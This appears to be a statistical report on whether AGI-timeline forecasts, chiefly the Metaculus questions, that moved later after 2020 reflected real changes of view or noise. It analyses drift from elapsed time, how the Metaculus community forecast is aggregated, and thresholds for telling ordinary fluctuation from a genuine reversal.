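# Were the AGI forecasts that moved later after 2020 real reversals or noise?

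## The forecasts, and what would count as a reversal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Since about 2020, many people have predicted when it will arrive, including AI researchers answering surveys, heads of AI companies, traders on prediction markets, and amateurs on forecasting websites. Most of these dates have moved earlier as AI improved. Several times, though, they moved later for a while, and it was hard to tell whether forecasters had changed their minds or the shift was only noise.

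The largest such episode came in 2025. Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast the probabilities of future events and are scored for accuracy. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes its question on the arrival of AGI as one of the site's most cited. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) gave even odds of such a system existing by April 2030. By late January 2026 that date had moved to November 2033, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* by the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026). By 26 July 2026 it was November 2030 on Metaculus. The forecast had moved about three and a half years later in under twelve months, then three years earlier in six. Either the forecasters changed their minds twice, or the number is a poor guide to what they thought.

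### Median dates and years remaining

A forecaster on Metaculus spreads probability across possible dates, giving more to the years that seem more likely. The median is the date that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before, and a 50% chance of arriving after or never, in the forecaster's view. Someone with a median of 2030 is not predicting that AGI will arrive that year. They may think 2027 is the single most likely year and still put a quarter of the probability after 2038.

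The Metaculus forecast of February 2025 had a similar shape, which statisticians call a long right tail. The lower quartile (the date with a 25% chance) fell in October 2026, three and a half years before the median, and the upper quartile (75%) fell in April 2038, eight years after it. The forecast put 1.7% of the probability after the end of 2199. The tail is long partly because AGI cannot arrive in the past but can be late by any amount. Limited resources may also lengthen it. Wiblin points out that AI companies have grown fast by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses, and that by about 2032, at current growth rates, there will be little left to draw on. The next big model might by then cost $1 trillion to train. If AGI has not arrived by that point, progress will probably slow to the pace at which the world can build chip factories. Anyone who accepts this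 argument will put a good deal of probability on the next several years and spread the rest thinly over decades.

The tail is a good reason to quote medians and not means. The 1.7% beyond 2199 is at least 170 years from the median, so it adds almost three years to the mean (0.017 × 170 ≈ 2.9), and a few eccentric forecasts could change that a lot. The tail has little effect on the median, but small changes in belief can move the median a lot where probability is spread thinly. In February 2025 the forecasters put 25 points of probability on the eight years after the median, about three points a year, compared with seven points a year between the lower quartile and the median. Moving five points from the years before 2030 to the far future would have made the median 8 to 19 months later. Later dates in the distribution move even more. Between February and August 2025, the lower quartile on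 Metaculus moved 14 months later, the median 27 months and the upper quartile 44. A two-year delay in the median can therefore reflect a fairly modest change in what people believe about the next few years.

Changes in a forecast can be measured by calendar date or by years remaining, which is the median date minus the date of the forecast. By calendar date, a forecast lengthens when its median moves later and shortens when it moves earlier. The two measures often disagree because the date of the forecast moves too. The Metaculus median was 5.1 years away in February 2025 and 4.3 years away in July 2026, so the median date had moved seven months later while the expected wait had become ten months shorter. By that summer, the lengthening of 2025 had been mostly undone when measured by calendar date, and more than fully undone when measured by years remaining. Because a calendar date tends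 to move slightly later as time passes without AGI, some allowance for that drift has to be subtracted from any lengthening before it counts as new information.

### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus runs two long-standing questions on the subject, and neither uses quite the definition of AGI given above. The harder one, question 5121, opened in August 2020; "the general-AI question" is a convenient name for it. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, reproduces the four tests that one system has to pass:

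1. It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test in which people and machine can send text, images and audio, and in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask the machine.
2. Given suitable robot hardware and instructions written for humans, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent.
3. It scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer dataset by the researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.
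4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

One good demonstration is enough for either of the first two. The system must also be "unified", so a chatbot combined with a separate robot controller would not qualify. For example, it should be able to report its progress aloud while it builds the car.

The question can resolve if somebody demonstrates all four abilities, if the developers confidently and credibly state that their system has them, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does. The resolution date is the date the system was first publicly described. Forecasters therefore have to guess whether anyone will bother to have a robot build a model Ferrari, and whether the committee would accept something close, as well as how fast AI will progress. A change of opinion on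 such points moves the median just as a change of opinion about AI does.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours argues in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that the definition is both too strict and too lax. The robotics test makes it too strict, because robots lag behind and a system could do remote office work or assist research long before it could build the car. It is too lax because none of the tests involves long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Both objections seem right, but they matter less for studying how forecasts changed than for studying the dates they gave, because a flawed definition can still register a change of view if it stays fixed. The robotics test remains a concern, since news about robots could move this median even if opinion about cognitive ability did not change.

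The easier and older question, number 3479, is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which opened in January 2020. According to its background text, the motive was that published surveys disagreed by decades. In one survey, half of the AI researchers gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2040, while a fifth put the 50% point at 2100 or later. The tests are tasks that a typical college graduate can do without much trouble. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* mentions two of them: solving the maths part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from a picture and without special training, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Again, one unified system has to pass every test. In July 2026 the question's median was September 2027, about three years before the median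 for general AI.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

The published figure, which Metaculus calls the Community Prediction, is the median of a single distribution that combines individual forecasts by weight. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest (n = N), and gives each a weight proportional to e^√n. By design, roughly √N people have to enter or update a forecast before the result changes substantially. The general-AI question had about 1,900 forecasters in July 2026, which makes √N about 44.

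The formula strongly favours recent forecasts. If all 1,900 people still had a forecast standing, the newest 60 or so forecasts carried half of the total weight, and the oldest 950 together carried about two millionths of it. In effect, the median reflects the views of the last couple of hundred people who made or updated a forecast.

A forecast's weight in the Metaculus aggregate depends on how many newer forecasts other people have submitted, not on its age. A forecast that its owner never revisits stays in the pool and keeps its weight until newer ones arrive, along with any probability it gave to dates that have since passed. Metaculus automatically withdraws neglected forecasts, but by default only after 10% of a question's lifetime, which is about 18 years for the general-AI question that runs from 2020 to the end of 2199. Forecasters can choose a different percentage, and they can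 also "reaffirm" an old forecast, which gives the same numbers the weight of a new one. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* recommends this as a way to sharpen the aggregate, but notes that it doesn't improve the forecaster's own score, so the people who return are quite likely to be those reacting to recent news.

The median can therefore move without anyone changing their mind. Between February and August 2025, the number of forecasters on the general-AI question rose from 1,499 to 1,741. If nobody else had updated their forecast in that time, the 242 newcomers would have held about 95% of the weight by August. Existing forecasters did update, so the true share was lower, but we can't tell from the totals by how much. Some of the median's move to later dates in 2025 may have come from a change in who was answering.

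The same caution applies to the long shortening that came before it. The median forecast for general AI was some 50 years away in 2020 and, according to 80,000 Hours, five years away within about four years. The steepest drop came between 2022 and 2023, when, as The Decoder reported, the general-AI median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 and the weak-AI median from October 2042 to January 2026. Meanwhile, the number of people forecasting weak AI grew from about 20 to 747. But drops of about 26 and almost 17 years within a single year are too large to attribute to newcomers alone, and they coincided with a large improvement in language models' abilities. Every move to later dates since 2020 has been small by comparison.

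### Three tests

Someone who calls a shift to later dates real may mean that it was too large to be ordinary fluctuation, the week-to-week movement of a median when no lasting change of view is occurring. They may instead mean that the shift lasted, or that the forecasters had good reasons for it, which later events bore out. These claims need different evidence.

A lengthening passes the first test if it exceeds both the drift from passing time and the series' ordinary fluctuation. Wiblin gives the Metaculus median at the start of 2025 as July 2031, whereas the February reading was April 2030. Whether news or noise caused the shift, the median moved fifteen months earlier within weeks, then moved later over the rest of the year. A series that can do this will sometimes move a year later without any significant cause. Passing the test shows that something changed, though on Metaculus the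 change could be in who was on the panel.

The second test is how much of a lengthening was later undone. A rebound is a shortening that follows a lengthening and undoes some or all of it. The share undone is the size of the rebound divided by the size of the lengthening. Counting from April 2030, the general-AI median moved 43 months later and then 36 months back, so the share undone was about 84%. Counting from Wiblin's July 2031, it was more than 100%. Even a sincere and widely held view can change within months. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, describes the earlier explanation of the lengthening as possibly the worst-timed thing its author had ever published, because opinion reversed just as the research for it was finishing, when programmers found that new AI agents could complete sizeable projects on their own.

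A rebound does not prove that lengthening the forecast was a mistake. A careful forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, should change with the news, but never in a direction the forecaster could have predicted, because the forecast should already include any predictable change. In symbols, p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)], where E is the average over everything that might happen in between. Discouraging news followed by encouraging news will move the median arrival date later and then earlier again without anyone having made an error. Regular rebounds would be stronger evidence of error, because forecasters could have predicted them and should have moved their forecasts less in the first place.

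Reasons are the hardest of the three to grade, since nobody can mark a median date right or wrong while AGI's arrival date is unknown. But many reasons have consequences that can be checked sooner. In January 2026 Wiblin listed several that had persuaded people during 2025. One was that AI models trained to reason about maths and code had not become much better at messier tasks, such as booking a flight. Another was that more than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, which the supply of chips would soon limit. People who found this convincing expected slower progress in 2026. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most had been too slow. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026; by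 September it had scored 94%.

That is evidence against any reason that implied a general slowdown, but a reason can also be true and still be a poor one for moving a forecast later. One popular argument in 2025 was that AI would not be very useful in practice until it could keep learning on the job, as a new employee does. By July 2026 Wiblin saw no progress on that problem, but the agents had become useful anyway.

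So a move can pass one test and fail another. A median might shift two years later because many people misread the same benchmark, and then stay there because nobody corrected them. A sound argument might persuade a dozen good forecasters but shift the median by only two months, which no one could tell apart from noise. Or a lengthening might rest on the best evidence of its day and disappear within months. This report applies all three tests to each lengthening below, starting with size, because a move that is indistinguishable from noise may have no reasons behind it to examine.

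## How much later a median moves when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds of AGI by April 2030, learns nothing surprising for a year, and then gives the same date again. The forecaster has become more optimistic, even though the date is the same. The original forecast put some probability on AGI arriving during that year. The year passed without it, so that probability has to go to later dates, and the median should have moved later too. The original forecast alone determines how much later.

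### The formula

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they estimate how much longer a patient who has survived so far is likely to live. *Estimation of mean residual life* (2017) traces the study of "median residual life" to Schmittlein and Morrison in 1981, and suggests using the median instead of the mean because the median does not depend on the whole right tail.

Let F(x) be the probability assigned to AGI arriving by date x in the original forecast. Suppose date t comes and AGI has not arrived.

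1. The forecast still has 1 − F(t) of its probability left.
2. Of this, F(m) − F(t) lies between t and some later date m.
3. The updated probability of arrival by m is therefore (F(m) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).
4. The new median is the date m that makes this fraction equal to 1/2. Multiplying out gives F(m) − F(t) = 1/2 − F(t)/2, and so F(m) = 1/2 + F(t)/2.

Wang, Crawford and colleagues (2023) give an equivalent formula in *reslife*, a paper on survival analysis software. If 10% of the forecast's probability was on dates that have now passed, the new median is the old 55th percentile.

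How fast the median moves depends on the hazard, which is the chance per year that AGI arrives given that it has not arrived yet. If f is the forecast's density (probability per year), differentiating the formula gives f(m) × dm/dt = f(t)/2. The hazard h(x) is f(x) / (1 − F(x)), and 1 − F(m) is half of 1 − F(t), so dm/dt = h(t)/h(m), which is today's hazard divided by the hazard at the median.

If the hazard is constant, that ratio is 1 and the median moves one year later per year. The median remaining wait stays the same, as it does for someone waiting to roll a six. If the hazard rises over time, the median moves more slowly. Wang and colleagues fit a rising hazard to data on breast-cancer patients. The median remaining time is 4.2 years for someone who has gone one year without the event and 2.9 years for someone who has gone ten. Over those nine years, the median date moves 7.7 years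 later, or about ten months per year.

AGI forecasts tend to have the opposite shape, with a higher hazard in the next several years than in the decades after. Wiblin's argument about chips and electricity running short is one reason to expect this. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a similar reason in reply to a reader: in its model, computing power and human labour grow more slowly in later years. When the hazard falls over time, each year that passes without AGI moves the median later by more than a year.

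### From February 2025 to January 2026

On 22 February 2025, the general-AI forecast on Metaculus had a lower quartile of 10 October 2026 (1.63 years away), a median of 4 April 2030 (5.11 years away) and an upper quartile of 18 April 2038 (13.15 years away). By 31 January 2026, 0.94 years had passed.

The formula uses the forecast's probability of AGI by that January, which is between zero and the lower quartile's 25%. Estimating it requires choosing a curve through the three published points. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a natural choice because waiting times cannot be negative and this forecast has a long right tail.

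1. The natural logarithms of the three waiting times are 0.49, 1.63 and 2.58. The quartiles of a bell curve lie 0.674 standard deviations either side of its median. The gap below the median implies a standard deviation of 1.70 and the gap above it 1.40, so take the average, 1.55.
2. The logarithm of 0.94 is −0.06, which is (−0.06 − 1.63) / 1.55 = −1.09 standard deviations from the median. A bell curve has 13.7% of its probability below that point, so F(t) = 13.7%.
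3. The new median is at 50% + 6.8% = 56.8% on the old curve, which is 0.172 standard deviations above the old median.
4. Converting back from logarithms, e^(1.63 + 0.172 × 1.55) is about 6.7 years after 22 February 2025, or late October 2031.

The drift is therefore about 1.6 years in just over eleven months. As a rough check, the curve has four to five percentage points of probability per year just after the old median, so covering 6.8 points takes about a year and a half. Using the upper gap's standard deviation of 1.40 throughout lowers F(t) to 11.3% and the drift to 1.1 years.

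The median moves by a different amount under other curves. Wang and colleagues list the exponential (constant hazard), Weibull and log-logistic curves among the standard ones. The table also includes the crudest method, which spreads probability evenly between adjacent published points.

| Curve | Inputs | Probability of AGI by 31 January 2026 | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Median | 12.0% | 11 months |
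| Log-normal | Median and upper quartile | 11.3% | 14 months |
| Log-normal | All three points | 13.7% | 19 months |
| Log-logistic | All three points | 14.4% | 19 months |
| Weibull | All three points | 17.6% | 24 months |
| Even spread | All three points | 14.4% | 28 months |

The two lowest figures come from curves that fit the data badly. An exponential with the right median puts the quartiles at April 2027 and May 2035, which is far too close together. The log-normal fitted without the lower quartile misplaces that quartile by four months, which matters because the lower quartile is the best guide to how much probability lay in the coming year.

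The highest figure is also doubtful. It comes from spreading probability evenly, which makes the probability per year drop abruptly at the median, from seven percentage points to three, so the median has to move further through the later years. Of the other curves, the Weibull comes within four months of both quartiles, while the three-point log-normal puts the upper quartile 16 months too late. But the Weibull leaves almost no probability after 2199, where the forecasters had put 1.7%, while the log-normal leaves about 1.1%.

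A drift of one and a half to two years therefore looks most likely, with the log-normal range of 1.1 to 1.6 years at the low end. That is a large part of the 43 months the median actually moved, but every curve in the table leaves at least 15 months unexplained.

Switching from calendar dates to years remaining doesn't remove the problem. In the three-point log-normal, the expected wait grows from 5.1 years to 5.7 with no news. This happens whenever the hazard falls fast enough, so a longer expected wait doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost confidence in AI progress.

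### Why a consistent forecast can drift

All this may seem to conflict with the rule for careful forecasters given earlier, p(today) = E[p(tomorrow)]. Mathematicians call a quantity that obeys it a martingale. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) derives the rule in a line. For any claim H and any evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

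The left side is today's probability. The right side is the average of the two probabilities the forecaster might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is.

The rule constrains only the average change in a forecast, so a change in one direction can still be much more likely than a change in the other. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2023) discusses a customer waiting for a cable engineer who is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to arrive at any moment between eight and four. If nobody has come by nine, the probability of an afternoon visit rises from 50% to 57%, and the customer could have been 87.5% sure in advance that this would happen. There was also a 12.5% chance that the engineer would arrive in the first hour, and the probability of an afternoon visit would then fall to zero. Weighted by their chances,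 the two outcomes still average 50%.

The same thing happens to a forecast of AGI by a fixed date. The log-normal above gives a 53.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. That falls to 46.1% if AGI has not arrived by January 2026 and rises to 100% if it has. The chance that it has is 13.7%, so the average is 0.137 × 100% + 0.863 × 46.1% = 53.5%, the same as the original forecast. The probability therefore falls whenever time passes without AGI and nothing else changes, even though the expected change is zero.

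Median dates are even less constrained, because a median doesn't have to stay the same on average. Suppose AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each month. Until it arrives, the median is always about 69 months away. Over the next month, there is a 99% chance that the median date moves one month later and a 1% chance that AGI arrives, which brings the date forward by about 69 months. On average, the median date moves about 0.3 months later. The mean date, 100 months away, does stay the same on average, but nobody quotes it, for the reasons given earlier.

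A median can move sharply earlier before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI needs one more breakthrough, which also has a 1% chance each month, and that after the breakthrough the median wait would be two years. Until the breakthrough, the median is always about nine years away, so it moves a month later every month. When the breakthrough comes, the median drops to two years away. The forecast would move later in small steps for years and then suddenly move about seven years earlier, even though the forecaster had been consistent throughout.

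### Can a good forecaster predict the next move?

One popular test of forecasters doesn't account for this. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, compares published forecasts in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* and remarks that "Good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update". A Bayesian is someone who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in. The writer then admits having a feeling about which way their own forecast will move next, and takes such feelings as a reason to move it now.

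Taken literally, the remark is false. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person should be 99% sure of becoming more confident, but has no reason to raise the probability beforehand, because there is a 1% chance of a much larger fall. The remark is therefore right about the average change in a probability but wrong about the likely direction of that change. It is wrong about both for a median date, as the monthly example shows.

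A forecaster with a hunch about which way the forecast will move next therefore also has to consider how far it might move in each direction. Someone who gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 might expect a 75% chance of going up to 64% and a 25% chance of dropping to 48%. Weighted by those chances, the average is 60%, so the forecast can stay as it is. If the drop were only to 58%, the average would be 62.5%, and the forecast should already be 62.5%. FutureSearch's advice is right in the second case. It is also more likely to be right when the hunch is that the median will move earlier, since that would take news strong enough to outweigh the drift.

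Carlsmith also says a consistent forecaster should never see more than a 1-in-x chance that a probability will one day be x times what it is now. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 should see at most a 50% chance that this estimate will ever reach 20%, and at most a 20% chance that it will reach 50%. Occasional sharp shortenings are therefore consistent with good forecasting. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derived a separate statistical test for whether a forecast moves back and forth too much overall.

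To judge whether a forecast reversed, drift should be subtracted from any move later and added to any move earlier, because the news behind a move earlier also had to offset the drift. A median that stayed at April 2030 from February 2025 to January 2026 would have hidden news that shortened the forecast by a year or more.

### What weakens the calculation

The formula applies to someone who revises their forecast continuously, and few people on Metaculus do. Metaculus warns that some forecasts "grow stale". A forecast's median doesn't move if its owner leaves it alone or merely reaffirms it. If everyone had left their forecasts alone from February 2025 to January 2026, the published median would have stayed at April 2030.

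The heavy weight on recent forecasts limits this problem, because anyone making a new forecast is unlikely to put much probability on dates that have already passed. But stale forecasts also distort the timing of changes. If someone forecasts in February and next updates in August, after a disappointing product launch, that update will combine six months of drift with a reaction to the launch, and an observer will probably attribute the whole change to the launch. In June 2025, Metaculus also announced changes to how it automatically withdraws old forecasts, so the share of stale forecasts may have changed partway through the period.

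Stale forecasts at the start of the period have the opposite effect. The calculation assumes that the February forecast put no probability on dates before 22 February 2025. If old forecasts had left three percentage points there, a fully revised median would already have been 1.5 percentage points further along the curve, or about three and a half months later. The median would then have made this overdue shift during 2025 as people updated their forecasts. The published quartiles don't show how large the shift was.

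The formula also treats the absence of AGI as a known fact, but when the definition is vague, people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived. FutureSearch concedes that some of the forecasters it compares fit its shared definition only with "a bit of a stretch". Around the start of 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog complained that, judging by posts on X, AI that could replace a lab's programmers was already here. One reader's impression is weak evidence of a wider dispute. If u is the chance that AGI, had it arrived, would have gone unrecognised so far, the formula becomes F(m) = 1/2 + (1 − u) × F(t)/2. With u at 20%, the three-point log-normal drift falls from 19 months to about 15. For the general-AI question u is probably close to zero, because people would notice a machine that assembled a model Ferrari and passed the other three tests, but it could be substantial for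 looser definitions.

The last difficulty suggests that the estimate is too low. By January 2026 a forecaster knew that AGI had not arrived, and could also look at the best systems and judge whether they were close. Someone who could rule out the next six months as well would have to remove all the probability before August 2026, which is 21% in the three-point log-normal, and the median would move about two and a half years later. The judgment about those six months counts as news rather than elapsed time, because it depends on what the systems could do. But it is very mild news, and a forecaster could learn it without thinking that progress had slowed.

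## Measuring ordinary fluctuation and setting a threshold

Subtracting the drift from a lengthening leaves the part that passing time can't explain. Some of that remainder may still be noise, because the Metaculus median moves even when little has happened in AI. To judge whether the remainder is large, we need to know how far the median usually moves over the same number of weeks.

### The procedure

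1. Get the series with its dates. Metaculus (2023) opened its aggregate forecasts on more than 7,000 questions to outside programmers. API documentation on Mintlify lists a question's full history of community predictions among the data that anyone with an access token can download. Goodheart Labs also charts AGI forecasts on a public dashboard.
2. Take the median on the same day each week and record the change in months. Monthly changes would leave only about 70 data points for the general-AI question since 2020.
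3. Measure the typical size of those changes with a robust measure of spread, meaning one that a few huge weeks can't dominate. One such measure subtracts the middle change from every change, drops the signs, takes the middle of the results and multiplies it by 1.48. For changes that follow a bell curve, this equals the standard deviation.
4. Subtract the elapsed-time drift from the lengthening under study.
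5. Multiply the weekly spread by the square root of the number of weeks in the episode.
6. Compare the results of steps 4 and 5. A remainder smaller than about two spreads is hard to tell from noise.

Step 4 matters more for long episodes than for short ones because drift grows in proportion to time, while noise grows more slowly. The three-point log-normal curve gave a drift of 19 months over 49 weeks, or about 0.4 months a week. The weekly noise is probably between one and two months, so the drift would be too small to notice in a single week. After about 20 weeks, the drift is larger than one spread.

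### The random-walk rule

The square root in step 5 comes from treating the median as a random walk, a series in which each change is independent of the changes before it. The variances (squared spreads) of independent changes add, so if one week's change has spread σ, the total change over n weeks has variance nσ² and spread σ√n. For example, the spread is twice the weekly spread over four weeks and seven times the weekly spread over 49 weeks.

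If a forecaster absorbed all news immediately, their median would behave roughly like this, apart from drift. The median of a crowd on a website behaves differently for several reasons.

Herding can keep weekly changes small even as the group's forecast drifts a long way over a year. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't bias the later ones. For a question that opened in 2020, that period ended long ago. Someone who now starts from the published median and adjusts it a little will stay close to the other forecasters and preserve whatever error the median contained.

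People also return to a question at different times, so a single piece of news can take months to reach the median, and a move in one week makes a move in the same direction more likely the next. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AGI forecasters do the same, a breakthrough will move the median too little at first, with the rest of the move following later, while minor news will move it too far, and part of that move will later reverse.

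The error in the simple rule, σ√n, depends on how strongly successive changes are correlated. If each week's change has correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation shrinks by a factor of ρ with each further week, the spread over many weeks is about σ√n × √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). A correlation of 0.3 makes the spread 36% larger than the simple rule implies, and a correlation of −0.3, which overreaction would produce, makes it 27% smaller.

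The rule can also fail when the group of forecasters changes. In a three-person example in the Metaculus help pages, the Community Prediction falls from 70% to 50% because one forecaster joins and another withdraws. *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, by Engelberg, Manski and Williams, documents the same problem in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which covers economic forecasters. The paper recommends following individuals over time and warns against treating changes in the aggregate as changes of expectation. That is good advice, but it requires individual histories, which are available from forecasters who publish dates under their own names but not from the published Metaculus median.

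With the full series, an analyst can check the random-walk rule, under which changes over 16 weeks should have four times the spread of weekly changes. If the ratio is six instead, the threshold for long episodes should be based on the 16-week changes.

### An estimate from seven readings

The full series isn't available, so the weekly spread below is an estimate from the few copies of the Metaculus page that were made close together. The median for the general-AI question was May 2033 on 25 October 2025 and June 2033 on 30 October. Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, has copies for 2026. Its *Metaculus Question* gives April 2033 for 26 February, and its *Metaculus AGI Question* gives September 2032 for 15 March. The median was August 2032 on both 20 and 31 March, and June 2032 on 21 April.

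The last column of the table divides the size of each change by the square root of the number of weeks it took, so that changes over different lengths of time can be compared.

| Interval | Change in median (months) | Weeks | Weekly equivalent (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 30 October 2025 | +1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 26 February to 15 March 2026 | −7 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 15 to 20 March 2026 | −1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
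| 20 to 31 March 2026 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 31 March to 21 April 2026 | −2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The middle value is 1.2, and multiplying by 1.48 gives a weekly spread of about 1.75 months. With so few changes, it makes sense to skip the subtraction in step 3. The ordinary standard deviation around zero is 2.2 months, and most of that comes from the seven-month fall.

Both figures probably overstate the noise of a calm period, because the four intervals in 2026 come from a rebound, when the median was falling and none of the four changes was upward. Subtracting a steady fall of 1.3 months a week lowers the standard deviation of those changes from 2.4 months to 1.8, but the real fall was surely not so steady. The October pair, the only one outside the rebound, gives an estimate of 1.2 months. Even that is shaky, because the readings are rounded to the nearest month and the true change could have been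 anything from a day to two months. A range of 1.2 to 2.2 months seems reasonable, with 1.75 as the working figure.

The choice of a robust measure is debatable. The apparent fifteen-month fall in early 2025 took about seven weeks, a weekly equivalent of 5.5 months. Adding it to the table leaves the robust figure at 1.75 but raises the ordinary standard deviation to 3.0. If the median sometimes jumps by a year for no good reason, such jumps are part of its ordinary fluctuation, and the robust figure sets the threshold too low. Jumps that respond to real news, however, should be left out. That seems the better reading of the spring of 2026, when people were finding out what the new AI agents could do. But it would be unfair to treat every large move earlier as news and every large move later as noise.

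These figures also apply only to a median six to eight years away, as it was on those dates. A spread of 1.75 months is about 2% of that wait. When AGI seems decades off, each year holds less probability, so the same small change in belief moves the median further. If the noise stays proportional to the wait, a median 30 years away has a weekly spread of about seven and a half months and, by the random-walk rule, a yearly spread of four and a half years. I am assuming that the noise is proportional, but a fixed threshold in months would be much too strict on recent forecasts or much too lenient on old ones.

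### Choosing the lowest and highest points

Most descriptions of a reversal measure from the lowest point on a chart to the highest point after it. This makes noise look like a change of view, because every random walk has a lowest and a highest point. For example, measuring from the start of 2025 instead of from February reduces that year's shift toward later dates from 43 months to 28.

Mathematicians have worked out how much the choice of start and end dates matters for Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. If the dates are fixed in advance, the walk has a 2.3% chance of ending more than two standard deviations above its start.

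If the start is fixed but the analyst picks the highest point afterwards, the chance that this peak is above the two-spread line is 4.6%, twice the chance that the path finishes above it. *The Brownian Drawdown Process* uses a mirror argument for this case. Reflecting a path that finishes above the line, from its first crossing onwards, gives an equally likely path that crosses the line but finishes below it. Paths that cross the line are therefore as likely to finish below it as above it.

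If the analyst picks both points, the measured rise is the upward equivalent of a maximum drawdown, the finance term for the largest fall from a peak. Without drift, rises and falls behave alike, so results about drawdowns apply here. *Results on the Supremum of Fractional Brownian Motion* (2009) cites a theorem of Paul Lévy's, by which the maximum drawdown has the same distribution as the walk's greatest distance from its start in either direction. That roughly doubles the chance again, to 9.1%. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) gives an exact expression for the average maximum drawdown, which comes to √(π/2), or about 1.25 spreads, even though the average change from start to finish is zero.

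To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the threshold must be 1.64 spreads if both dates were fixed in advance and 2.24 if the analyst picked both. A weekly spread of 1.75 months gives the thresholds below, in months, for a lengthening after subtracting drift. The last column shows the stricter threshold for weekly spreads of 1.2 and 2.2 months.

| Weeks | One spread | Threshold, dates fixed in advance | Threshold, low and high points picked | Range for picked points |
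|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10–18 |
| 26 | 9 | 15 | 20 | 14–25 |
| 49 | 12 | 20 | 27 | 19–35 |
| 104 | 18 | 29 | 40 | 27–50 |

For picked points, the number of weeks is the length of chart that the analyst searched, which may be much longer than the episode. Six years of data offer many chances to find a 49-week rise, so the 49-week row is too lenient. The 312-week figure would be too strict, since it allows for rises that take years. If the full series is available, a better method is to cut the weekly changes into blocks of a few weeks, which preserves some of the correlation between them, then shuffle the blocks, rebuild the series and find its largest 49-week rise. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a rise as large as the real one.

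### Comparing figures that don't match

Sometimes a reversal appears because two figures measure different things. In 2023 The Decoder's headline used 2026, the date from the weak-AI question, when the general-AI median was October 2031. By February 2025 the general-AI median had moved 18 months earlier, to April 2030. Comparing that date with the 2026 in the headline would wrongly suggest that the forecast had moved about four years later.

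The two questions can move in opposite directions. Between 30 October 2025 and 20 March 2026, the weak-AI median moved almost six months later, from 17 October 2027 to 11 April 2028, according to the copy on Longterm Wiki. Over the same 20 weeks, the general-AI median moved ten months earlier.

Comparing the year someone once called most likely with the median they give now is a similar mistake, because the two can be years apart in the same forecast.

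Forecasts can also be misdated, because archives label a page with the day they stored it, and the forecast on it may be older. Copies of a Metaculus page stored under 26 July and 26 October 2026 both give a general-AI median of 8 November 2030, with the same quartiles and the same 670 comments. A live forecast would be very unlikely to stay exactly the same for three months, so the October copy must repeat an older page. Treating it as an October reading would make the forecast look stable over those months without evidence that it was.

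The July label gives only the latest possible date for the page. The page lists a question about Italian gas storage on 15 May 2026 as resolved, so it dates from between mid-May and late July. The rebound from 21 April, in which the median moved 19 months earlier, therefore took between three and a half and fourteen weeks. With a one-week spread of 1.75 months, that is a move of about six spreads over the shorter period or three over the longer one. The earlier 2026 copies are easier to date because the charts on the two Longterm Wiki pages run up to the day before each page was fetched.

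### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test can show whether forecasters change their minds too much in general, which a threshold for one episode can't. It is based on the idea that someone who keeps revising a probability should, on average, be learning something.

Let p be the probability of an event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line. If p changes to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

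(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q),

and p − q averages zero by the martingale rule.

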